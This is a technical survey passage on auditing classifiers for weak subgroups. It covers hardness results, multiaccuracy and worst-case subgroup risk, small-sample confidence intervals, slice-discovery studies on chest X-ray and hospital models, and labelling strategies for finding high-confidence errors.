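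If a few false alarms are acceptable, the researchers recommend a weaker guarantee that limits the false discovery rate. They applied it to records of 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which people who did not reoffend were classified as high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group under 25.

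The family of groups must be restricted in some way. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that a family that includes every possible set includes the set of all the model's errors.

### Why a complete search is computationally hard

Kearns and colleagues explain why testers need large families of groups. Suppose race and gender are independent and evenly split in a population, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of men, women, black people and white people alike. Testers would have to check combinations of race and gender to find that it rejects every black woman and every white man.

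With 30 yes/no attributes, there are more than a billion groups of the form "has all of these attributes". The number of examples needed to estimate every group's error rate grows with the number of attributes, not with the number of groups, so getting enough data is less of an obstacle than searching the groups for one on which the classifier does badly.

The study measures a violation as a group's share of the data multiplied by its gap from the average, in either the rate of positive predictions or the rate of false positives. Searching for groups with violations is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, some rule in a family predicts the labels better than chance, and the task is to find a rule that also beats chance, though perhaps by less.

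For example, suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The violation is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Guessing "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else predicts the classifier's decisions correctly 62% of the time, which is better than chance. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group that the classifier treats differently, either the people the rule selects or those it leaves out.

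Computer scientists have strong evidence that weak agnostic learning is hard. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem efficiently for all data, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes or lie on one side of a flat boundary. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor for a family of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning for that family. Under cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case learning time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

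Auditing is only partly easier when the data are simpler. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, assumed that the attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They found an efficient approximate method for groups whose flat boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit for flat boundaries in general, again under cryptographic assumptions. A boundary through the centre puts half of the data on each side, so the efficient method does not cover rare slices.

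These theorems concern the worst case, and testers' actual data may be much easier. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to audit classifiers on a dataset with 18 protected attributes and found that it worked well in practice. A small enough family can also be searched exhaustively, as SubROC does. But when a fast search of a rich family finds nothing, the tester generally can't tell whether the search missed something.

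### Multiaccuracy: learning to predict the errors

The link between auditing and learning also suggests a practical method, which is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, apply this idea to classifiers with two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the model's predicted probability of class 1 and $y(x)$ the true label, 0 or 1. The difference $f(x) - y(x)$ is the residual. A model is multiaccurate for a family of test functions $\mathcal{C}$ if

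$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x))\big] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

A test function can be 1 inside a slice and 0 outside it. Suppose a slice makes up 5% of the data and the model's predictions there are too high by 0.4 on average. The expression then equals 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the model fails the test if $\alpha$ is below 0.02.

The auditor, a simple model such as a regression or a small decision tree, learns to predict the classifier's residual from the inputs. If its predictions correlate with the residuals of new examples, they identify a region where the classifier is systematically wrong. A program then adjusts the classifier's predictions in that region and fits the auditor again.

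A network trained to classify faces as male or female had an overall error rate of 9.9% on PPB, a collection of photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. Its error rate was 39.8% for dark-skinned women and 0% for light-skinned men. The auditor learned from 855 other PPB images. Its inputs were embeddings from a separate network and included no labels for gender or skin colour. In the first round, the three test images with the highest scores all showed women. In the second, the highest-scoring images all showed dark-skinned women.

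After five rounds of correction, the error rate for dark-skinned women was 12.5%. The rate for dark-skinned men rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Retraining the last two layers of the original network instead brought the error rate for dark-skinned women down to 6.8%, but that requires access to the network's weights.

A guarantee for rare slices is much harder to get than an improvement. Kim and colleagues proved that if a test function matches the labels well enough on a slice that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the data, the model's error rate there is at most

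$$\frac{2(\alpha + \tau)}{\gamma},$$

where $\tau$ measures how far the test function is from a perfect match. For a slice that makes up 2% of the data, a guaranteed error rate of 10% would require $\alpha + \tau$ to be no more than 0.001. The number of examples needed grows with $1/\alpha^2$, which is a million even when $\tau$ is 0, and it grows further with the complexity of the family.

### The worst group of a given size

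A tester may not want to list any groups at all and may instead ask how badly the model could do on any group above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this worst-case risk. Let $Z$ be the attributes that can define a group, and let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's average loss on inputs with those attributes. For groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst-case risk is

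$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains all such groups. The solution is simple: sort the inputs by $\mu(Z)$ and average the worst share $\alpha$. Finance uses the same quantity, under the name conditional value at risk, to measure extreme losses. *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes that this average is an upper limit on the loss of any group of that size, including groups that nobody has labelled.

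The definition adds no information beyond accuracy if each example counts separately and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The worst-case risk is then the overall error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, however the errors are spread. For a model with a 5% error rate, the risk is 100% for groups that make up 5% of the data, because the errors form such a group. For groups of 10%, it is 50%, because the worst group contains all the errors and an equal number of correct answers. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves a related theorem, in which the worst-case risk for this kind of loss depends on the model only through its ordinary error rate.

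Averaging the loss over similar inputs makes worst-case risk a useful measure. Suppose models A and B both have an error rate of 5%. Model A makes errors at the same rate by day and at night. Model B has an error rate of 32% on night-time images, which make up 10% of the data, and 2% on the rest. The table compares the worst-case risk before and after averaging the errors within day and within night.

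| Smallest group allowed | Raw errors, either model | Averaged, model A | Averaged, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 17% |

Li, Namkoong and Xia also set a highest acceptable risk and look for the smallest group size at which the worst-case risk does not exceed it. If the highest acceptable error rate is 20%, that size is about 17% of the data for model B. The guarantee covers all groups of at least that size, without anyone having to list them.

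Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for ignoring purely accidental groups, because a predictor can be expected to do well only on groups that someone could have identified from the available data. Suppose a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast looks poor on the two dry days, but nobody could have picked those days out in advance.

$\mu(Z)$ has to be estimated, because each example supplies only a single loss. Li, Namkoong and Xia train another model to predict the loss from $Z$, then use separate data to estimate the average over the worst group and correct for the loss model's errors. If $Z$ is a whole image, hardly any two examples share the same value, so the result depends on which images the loss model treats as similar. If the loss model didn't distinguish day from night, model B would appear to perform as evenly as model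 A.

### What ten examples can prove

A slice found by a sound method may still contain too few examples to say much. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a cautious way to measure the uncertainty. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) gives its limits for $x$ correct answers out of $n$ as

$$\big(Q_{0.025}(x,\ n-x+1),\quad Q_{0.975}(x+1,\ n-x)\big),$$

where $Q$ is a quantile of the Beta distribution with the two parameters in brackets. For a perfect score, the lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would get all $n$ answers right only 2.5% of the time. With ten examples, that means solving $p^{10} = 0.025$, which gives 69%.

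| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If the model's overall accuracy is 95%, a score of 8 out of 10 on a slice is compatible both with no weakness and with failure on more than half of such inputs. A score of 5 out of 10 does indicate a weakness, provided that nobody chose the slice for its errors, but it gives almost no information about how large the weakness is. Even a score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with failure on 30% of such inputs.

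The simpler formula used earlier for the 200-image slice fails here, because it gives a margin of error of zero for 10 correct answers out of 10. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends other intervals for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower than Clopper–Pearson. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that a nominal 95% Wilson interval contained the true value at least 89% of the time, with the lowest coverage at a sample size of 11 and a true accuracy of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval almost always contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

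Even a large dataset can contain too few examples of a group to support a conclusion about it. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares two models that predict death in hospital, using records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions. It ranks 158 patient groups by how much the models' AUCs differed and how many patients died. Heart patients aged 80 or over ranked highest but were too few for a reliable conclusion. In nine groups, the difference between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum, but only one of those groups, heart patients of all ages, was large enough to give the test adequate power.

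Testers can use a formula from Repantis and colleagues to choose the size of a holdout set. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% on a slice and 5% elsewhere, and a tester wants an 80% chance of seeing a difference of at least ten percentage points in the holdout set. The tester needs about 120 holdout examples if the slice makes up half of the data, but about 2,300 if it makes up 2%, with about 46 of those from the slice. Neither figure includes the examples needed to find the slice.

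Showing that a slice is safe takes even more data. To establish with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%, a tester needs 59 examples from the slice, and the model must get every one right. If the slice makes up 1% of the data, finding those 59 means labelling about 5,900 random examples.

### Inputs that the data lack

These guarantees apply to the population that supplied the held-out data. Two models can give the same answer on every held-out example even if one of them always fails on a kind of input that the data do not contain. Every test and interval computed from those answers is then the same for both models, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart.

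Collecting more data from the same source helps only if the missing inputs occur there. If a kind of input makes up 1 in 5,000 cases, a random sample of 10,000 contains two on average and none about 14% of the time. If the sample contains none, the tester can be fairly confident that such inputs make up less than about 0.03% of that source. The tester cannot infer from their absence how accurate the model is on them or how common they are elsewhere.

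The face classifier that Kim and colleagues examined was 98.4% accurate on test images from CelebA, which also supplied its training data. CelebA has no labels for race, so the team could not use it to measure the error rate for dark-skinned women. They measured that rate, 39.8%, on PPB, a dataset that other researchers had built to include enough people of each gender and skin colour.

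## Automated searches on patient data

Several teams have also run searches on medical models and real patient data, where the weaknesses arose on their own and nobody planted them.

### A classifier of enlarged hearts

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They used CheXpertPlus, a set of 223,228 images with unusually full records of the patients and the imaging. The model was right on 87% of the 22,281 test images. It correctly classified 94% of the images without the condition (its specificity) but only 47% of those with it (its sensitivity). These figures imply that about 15% of the test images show an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "no" would be right on about 85%, only about two percentage points less than the model.

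To look for weak slices, the team simplified Domino by dropping the true labels from its mixture model, which then groups images only by their CLIP embeddings and the classifier's predictions. A hospital can therefore assign a new patient to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis. But the search doesn't use information about which predictions are wrong, so the team measured the errors after grouping the images.

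Fifteen groups were fitted to the validation images, and each test image was then assigned to one of them. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups taken from the records, such as women or patients over 60. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 fitted groups and 8 of the 17 record groups differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images.

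Part of the difference in range probably comes from how finely each method divides the data. The discovered groups held 223 to 4,354 images, while the record groups, each defined by a single attribute, held 711 to 18,894. Defining the record groups by two or three attributes at once would probably have widened their range too.

| Group | Typical features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
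| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole test set | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, back-to-front view, pacemakers, Pacific Islanders | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Positive predictions, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A2 | Side view | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| A6 | None found | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
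| A0 | Men, high body-mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A7 | Back-to-front view | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

### Groups with and without an explanation

To describe each group, the team checked which recorded attributes were clearly more common inside it than outside. The view influenced the grouping most. Side views rarely shared a group with frontal ones, and the frontal images tended to separate by the direction of the X-ray beam. Radiologists prefer the back-to-front direction for judging heart size because the opposite direction makes the heart look larger. Support devices such as tubes and wires were typical of four groups. Pacemakers were typical of A10, although pacemaker labels existed for only 200 test images. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and race had hardly any.

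Several groups remained partly or wholly unexplained. A6 had no strong link to anything in the records. Two groups of side views, A1 and A13, had similar profiles, but the model's accuracy was 91% on one and 85% on the other. For such groups, Bissoto and colleagues recommend that an expert check the images for a feature missing from the records. Meanwhile, a hospital can refer patients in a weak group to a specialist.

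A description can also fit a group without predicting how well the model does on other patients who match it. The model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in A0, and the team suggests manual review for patients who share that group's characteristics, high body-mass index and male sex. Yet in the same study, sensitivity was 47% for morbidly obese patients and 48% for men, about the same as for everyone. A second search, using different embeddings, found a group of older patients with a sensitivity of 17%, but sensitivity for all patients over 60 was 45%. The zebras with people posed the same problem. It may be sensible to manually review the patients the algorithm assigns to the group, but a rule based on the description would include many patients for whom the model works as well as usual.

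### The worst group

Group A5 has the lowest accuracy, 0.61, and 61% of its images show an enlarged heart. Those two numbers agree for a simple reason. The model called about 98% of the group positive, so it was right about nearly all the enlarged hearts and wrong about nearly all the others:

$$0.61 \times 0.984 + 0.39 \times 0.017 \approx 0.61.$$

For any model and any images, a group made up entirely of positive predictions has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy equal to its share of true positives. A5 is almost such a group, so its extreme figures mostly reflect how the algorithm formed it.

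It is fairer to compare A5 with the model's other positive predictions. The figures for the whole test set imply that roughly 58% of all positive predictions were correct, so those in A5 were no less reliable than usual. A5 shows that many of the model's positive predictions are wrong, which a tester could learn without any search, but it does not identify a kind of X-ray on which the model does worse.

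Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on how common the disease is, so prevalence alone cannot explain the differences between groups, as Bissoto and colleagues point out. But all three depend on which scores a group contains. Suppose a model gives three enlarged hearts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and four normal hearts scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The enlarged heart scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one enlarged and one normal heart, for an AUC of 0.92. Among the four images with scores above 0.5, it scores higher in only two of three pairs, so the AUC drops to 0.67 even though the model and its scores have not changed.

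A model's AUC can also be lower in a group because its patients are similar to one another. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart-disease model whose AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model of long-term opioid use after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. When they selected White patients with characteristics similar to those of the Black patients, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The Black patients varied more in their risk, which made them easier to rank.

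The search is therefore partly circular. It groups images by the model's predictions, and the error rates that differ between the groups are calculated from those same predictions. Groups with mostly negative predictions have low sensitivity and high specificity, the reverse of A5.

In the study's forerunner, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied the same method to photographs of skin lesions and found a group with only 5% accuracy. It held 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The team had set $\gamma$, the weight Domino gives the predictions when forming groups, to 50 for these images, compared with 10 for X-rays.

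### What survives the objection

The links to view and devices are more informative, because the search did not use the patient records. A2, a group of side views, is also hard to explain as a product of the predictions. The published figures imply that the model called about 12% of A2's images positive, the same share as in the whole test set. Yet it found only 36% of the enlarged hearts in A2, compared with 45% for side views in general. Something other than the view may set these images apart, though the margin of error is eight points either way. Only A5 had an AUC significantly different from that of the remaining images.

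The evidence on pacemakers is mixed. When the team replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text, the search again found a group marked by pacemakers, with 73% accuracy. It also found a near copy of A5, which was expected because the predictions had not changed. A10 looks weak mainly because the model produces more false positives there. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was about 76% in A10 and 70% in the whole test set.

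Bissoto and colleagues then retrained the model to do better on whichever group it handled worse, the images in A10 or the rest. Balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The starting figure matches the model's overall balanced accuracy, so it is not evidence that the model did worse on pacemaker images before retraining. The gain of about three points could also be due to chance, since only 200 images had labels.

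A test with planted failures gave a clearer result. The team added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to the X-rays, each on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. Without labels for the marks, the search found separate groups for all four combinations, whose accuracies reflected the true gaps. However, both marks were easy to see, and the bias was strong.

### Readable groups from hospital records

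Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, used a method called AFISP, which searches for errors directly and returns descriptions that a doctor can read. They tested it on a model that uses hospital records, not images, to predict which patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built the model themselves, following the design of a system in use at 19 hospitals. The evaluation data covered 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network.

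The user first chooses the characteristics that may define a group. The team chose 91, including more than 80 medical conditions. AFISP estimates the model's expected loss for patients with each set of characteristics and selects the share of the data with the highest expected loss, much like the worst-case risk of the previous section. The model's AUC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. The team set a minimum AUC of 0.944, which a simpler model had achieved, and the AUC for the worst 10% of patients was below it.

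A second algorithm looks for rules that use up to three characteristics to separate these patients from the rest. AFISP keeps a rule only if the AUC among the patients who fit it is significantly below the minimum, after correction for the number of rules. Thirteen rules remained. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. The AUC was 0.83 for 306 patients with sepsis and acute respiratory failure, and 0.93 for 3,035 patients transferred from a nursing facility. The rules overlap heavily, since eight of the 13 involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure.

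SliceFinder checked all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics and found 748 weak slices, including all 13 that AFISP found. Because both searches used the same patients, their agreement shows only that AFISP's list is a reasonable summary of the longer one. In 50 simulations with one planted weak group, AFISP found the group 83% of the time and SliceFinder found it 95% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. AFISP's main advantage is that it is faster when there are many characteristics.

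Some of the AUCs may be low because the patients are similar. People with sepsis and respiratory failure are nearly all seriously ill, which makes them harder to rank than a mixture of mild and severe cases. A retraining test suggests that this does not fully explain the worst group's low AUC. The original model was trained on data from only one hospital. When the team added patients from the other hospitals who fitted that group's description, the AUC improved both within the group and overall. With 2,000 such patients in the training data, the group's AUC was similar to those of many other groups on the list. Subbaswamy and colleagues could not check the 13 groups outside the Johns Hopkins network.

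*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used decision trees to search for differences in clinical risk models' performance. Many of the patterns reappeared in separate parts of the data, which is some evidence that such groups are repeatable. Most of the groups involved three or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them. However, the groups changed with the performance measure, so a tester has to decide in advance which kind of error matters.

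### Explaining a gap between men and women

A search can also help explain a known performance gap. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in models that detect collapsed lungs.

The method clusters images with and without the disease separately, so no cluster contains both misses and false alarms. It ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the true answer. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a collapsed lung that is present, that image contributes $(1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.49$ to the average. The best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain, the cue that Oakden-Rayner had found by examining errors.

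The team then tested whether drains explained the gap between the sexes, this time without using the clusters. The model rated a collapsed lung as more likely when a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women, which should lead to more false alarms among men. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes in the ordinary test data, but not after the team equalised the share of patients with drains. A small difference could remain undetected, but drains appear to account for much of the gap.

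The search also turned up a new cue that models may use to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse or incomplete expansion of the lung. Olesen and colleagues noticed heart-monitor (ECG) cables in some clusters and labelled 100 random images from each of four clusters.

| Patients | Images with cables, worst cluster | Images with cables, best cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
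| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

One would expect this if the model treated cables as a sign of the disease. The comparison is more informative than a cluster of positive predictions because it is between patients with the same diagnosis and anyone can see the cables. But patients with cables may also be sicker or have other visible differences. The team did not repeat the balancing test for cables, so the role of cables is less certain than that of drains.

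### When patient details are missing

Many hospitals and public datasets lack the records needed to describe a group. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPRA, which estimates the missing details from the image. A separate network predicts each attribute on a list, such as age band, sex or image quality. CAPRA then corrects the predictions using a small set of images whose true details are known. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that a patient is over 60, but only 70% of the labelled patients it places in that band are over 60. With equal weight on both figures, CAPRA would use a probability of 80%.

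The team tested CAPRA on photographs of retinas and skin lesions, and on chest X-rays. On retinal images, CAPRA's groups matched the true records for 83% of images on the attribute most closely tied to failure, compared with 38% for clusters based on the images alone. On chest X-rays, CAPRA did no better than those clusters (70.5% against 72.2%). Most of the benefit on retinal images came from knowing the true details of 2% to 5% of the patients.

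The groups can also guide retraining. Adding CAPRA improved accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons across five training methods and the three kinds of image. In the exception, worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for the method that had already done best on them. CAPRA's estimates can be wrong for individual patients, and it examines only the attributes on its list, so it would miss a weakness that depends on chest drains if the list didn't include them.

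### Failures in the image signal

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that clustering a classifier's embeddings can miss failures because training encourages the network to ignore differences unrelated to the disease, such as the scanner or the processing of the image. The embeddings may then contain little trace of these differences, so clustering cannot group images by them, even if they contribute to errors.

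The argument is too strong if taken literally, because a difference in the signal that had no effect on the embedding could not affect the prediction either. A weaker version is plausible. If noise hides the signs of disease, the embedding of a sick patient's X-ray may resemble that of a healthy patient's. The noise would still affect the embedding, but the image would be grouped with those of healthy patients instead of with other noisy images, so nobody looking at the cluster would identify noise as the cause of the error.

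The study describes each X-ray by its frequencies instead of an embedding. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail and noise. The method averages the strength of each frequency over all directions to get a profile of each image, then groups images whose profiles have a similar shape. The researchers trained a classifier on CheXpert for each of three conditions and tested the classifiers on CheXpert and three other collections.

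The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. Group size and label mix therefore don't explain the extra variation, but differences between image collections could. The test images came from four collections, and the classifiers did better on some than on others. If the frequency profiles partly separated the collections, the groups would differ in AUC even if frequency had no effect within any collection.

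Within single collections, the study's largest drops were among outliers. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection, the AUC was 0.835 overall and 0.645 for the worst slice, while groups based on age, sex or view stayed between 0.824 and 0.863. The worst slice combines all the clusters with fewer than ten images, so its images may not resemble one another. The AUC was lower for outliers than for all images in seven of nine combinations of condition and outside collection, and higher in the other two. On CheXpert, which the classifiers were trained on, they did about as well on outliers as on other images.

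These results suggest that unusual frequency profiles can help flag unreliable predictions at a new hospital. The study did not test the argument about embeddings, because it compared its method with two detectors of unusual images, not with a search such as Domino or Spotlight.

### Judging a search without a list of failures

Patient data contain real rare conditions, doubtful labels and overlapping causes, which planted failures only imitate. But there is no complete list of true failures to check a search's results against, so nobody can tell whether a group without a theme, such as A6, reflects an unrecorded condition or an arbitrary division of the images.

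Researchers have to judge the results in other ways, and they disagree about whether a larger or smaller accuracy gap between groups is better. Bissoto and colleagues count a large gap as a success, while Li and colleagues treated a smaller one as better when they compared methods on chest X-rays. In that comparison, the gap was 81.3 points for clusters based on images alone, 22.5 for CAPRA's groups and 6.3 for groups based on the true records. Clustering can therefore produce a far larger gap than grouping by the recorded attributes does. A small gap does not prove that the groups are good either, since dividing a large dataset at random would also produce one.

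A gap may also be real without being a fault in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually perform better on some than on others, because their data differ. For instance, if signs of disease are faint in one group, any model may do worse on it. Retraining on more examples, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did, is one way to find out whether a gap can be reduced.

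*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* planted failures in chest X-ray classifiers and searched for them with a version of Domino. In two of its experiments, the weak slice depended on whether the X-ray showed a front or side view, which is listed in the image's technical record. A search using only those records had a precision-at-10 of 0.909 when the slice was rare in training, but 0.364 when the slice had wrong labels. In the second case, more than half of the runs returned no usable group. These runs could be recognized as misses because the failure had been planted. If the failure had occurred naturally, a tester could have taken the empty result as a sign that the model had no weak slice.

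## Testing with newly labelled and generated inputs

Searching labelled data cannot reveal failures on kinds of input that the data lack. To find those failures, testers can label new inputs or generate them. New inputs are often easy to get, since hospitals take X-rays every day and the web is full of photographs and text. Labelling them is expensive, so a tester who can afford only a few hundred labels must choose which inputs to label.

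Several methods look specifically for high-confidence errors, which a system that refers only doubtful cases to a person would miss.

### Spending a labelling budget

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early algorithm for this search. The tester picks a class for which false alarms are harmful and collects unlabelled inputs that the model assigns to that class with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the experiments). The method uses only the model's predictions and confidences, so it also works on a commercial product whose weights and training data are secret.

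The algorithm first divides these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A standard program lists common combinations of features, such as the presence of one word and the absence of another. The algorithm then picks combinations one at a time until every input belongs to a group. It gives priority to combinations that are short enough to read and that form large groups of similar inputs, distinct from the other groups.

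It then has to divide the labels among the groups. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. Here each group is a machine and each error found is a payout. The algorithm labels one random input from every group, and after that always draws from the group $i$ with the highest value of

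$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the group's average payout, $N_i$ the number of labels spent on it and $N$ the number spent in total. The second term is large for groups with few labels.

Suppose 10 labels in group A have revealed 4 errors and 2 labels in group B have revealed none. A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next label goes to B. If the classifier is correct on every new input from B, B gets three labels in a row before A's score overtakes it. The full method also subtracts a small labelling penalty from each reward and gives older results less weight as a group runs out of unlabelled inputs.

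In one experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and only cats of other colours. The model then called many pale dogs cats. Three of the groups were white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The algorithm used many labels on the two groups of dogs and few on the white cats, where the model made few errors. With labels for 20% of the inputs, the method did better than choosing inputs at random, by low confidence, or by how little they resembled the training data, even though the last strategy had access to the training data.

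The method assumes that high-confidence errors are concentrated in groups that the available features can describe. If the errors were spread evenly over the groups, the algorithm could do no better than random selection. Three of the four experiments nearly guaranteed that errors would be concentrated, because the team had removed particular kinds of example from the training data. The fourth was more natural, with a model trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books.

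### Errors that the confidence already predicts

Some errors are expected at any confidence below 100%. If a model is well calibrated, 35% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.65 are wrong, and finding those errors adds no information beyond the confidence itself. A search can therefore collect many "high-confidence" errors by selecting inputs with confidence just above the threshold.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, answer this objection with the standardized discovery ratio. It is modelled on a medical statistic that compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. For a set $Q$ of labelled inputs with confidences $c_q$, the ratio is

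$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found in } Q}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}.$$

A set of 100 inputs with a mean confidence of 0.90 should contain about 10 errors, so finding 25 gives a ratio of 2.5. Another search might find more errors, such as 30 in 100 inputs with a mean confidence of 0.70, but its ratio would be only 1.

Maurer and Bennette also designed a search that favours surprising errors. The reward for finding an error made with confidence $c$ is $\ln(1/(1-c))$, which is 2.3 at 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. The search tries to spread the errors it finds across the data. They compared it with three others, including the bandit method, on four datasets with a limit of 100 labels. All four searches had similar ratios on the two datasets where the model was overconfident mainly near the threshold. On the other two, the new search usually did best. Its median ratio on photographs of cats and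 dogs was 1.6 times that of the bandit method.

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* proves that if the expected ratio for a random sample is above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. The proof does not cover inputs chosen by a search, where the ratio can be above 1 even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.90, and 200 of the images were taken at night. It gets 60 of the night-time images wrong and 40 of the other 800. With 100 errors in 1,000, the model is perfectly calibrated at this level, yet a search that labelled only night-time images would find a ratio of about 3. That would be a valuable discovery about night-time images, but not evidence about the model's overall calibration.

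Small samples can also mislead. If a tester labels 20 random inputs that a well-calibrated model classifies with confidence 0.90, the expected number of errors is two, but there is a 13% chance of finding at least four, which gives a ratio of observed to expected errors of 2 or more.

### Images that are too easy to flip

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances* uses adversarial perturbations to decide which images to label. For each image $x$, a program looks for a small change that flips the model's prediction. It starts from a heavily altered version that the model already classifies differently, then moves it towards the original in random steps, keeping only steps after which the prediction is still flipped. The size of the remaining change is compared with what is typical for the model's confidence $c_x$:

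$$\text{adversarial distance}(x) = \text{change needed for } x - \text{typical change at confidence } c_x.$$

If images classified with confidence 0.90 typically need an average change of 5 brightness levels per pixel to flip the prediction, and one image needs only 2, its distance is −3. The search labels the images with the lowest distances first. The idea is that a prediction that is unusually easy to flip may rest on a fragile cue, and that the model's confidence in it is too high. Finding the change that flips each prediction takes many queries to the model but no labels.

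The team tested the search on three classifiers, each with a different planted problem. The training photographs for one contained no black cats, another was tested on grey versions of colour photographs, and the third had been trained for too long. Each search chose 50 images from a random set of 2,000, and the team repeated this 1,000 times. On the cat and dog classifier, the new search had an average ratio of about 4 after 20 labels and more than 2 after 50. The ratios for the other searches, including the bandit method, stayed close to 1.

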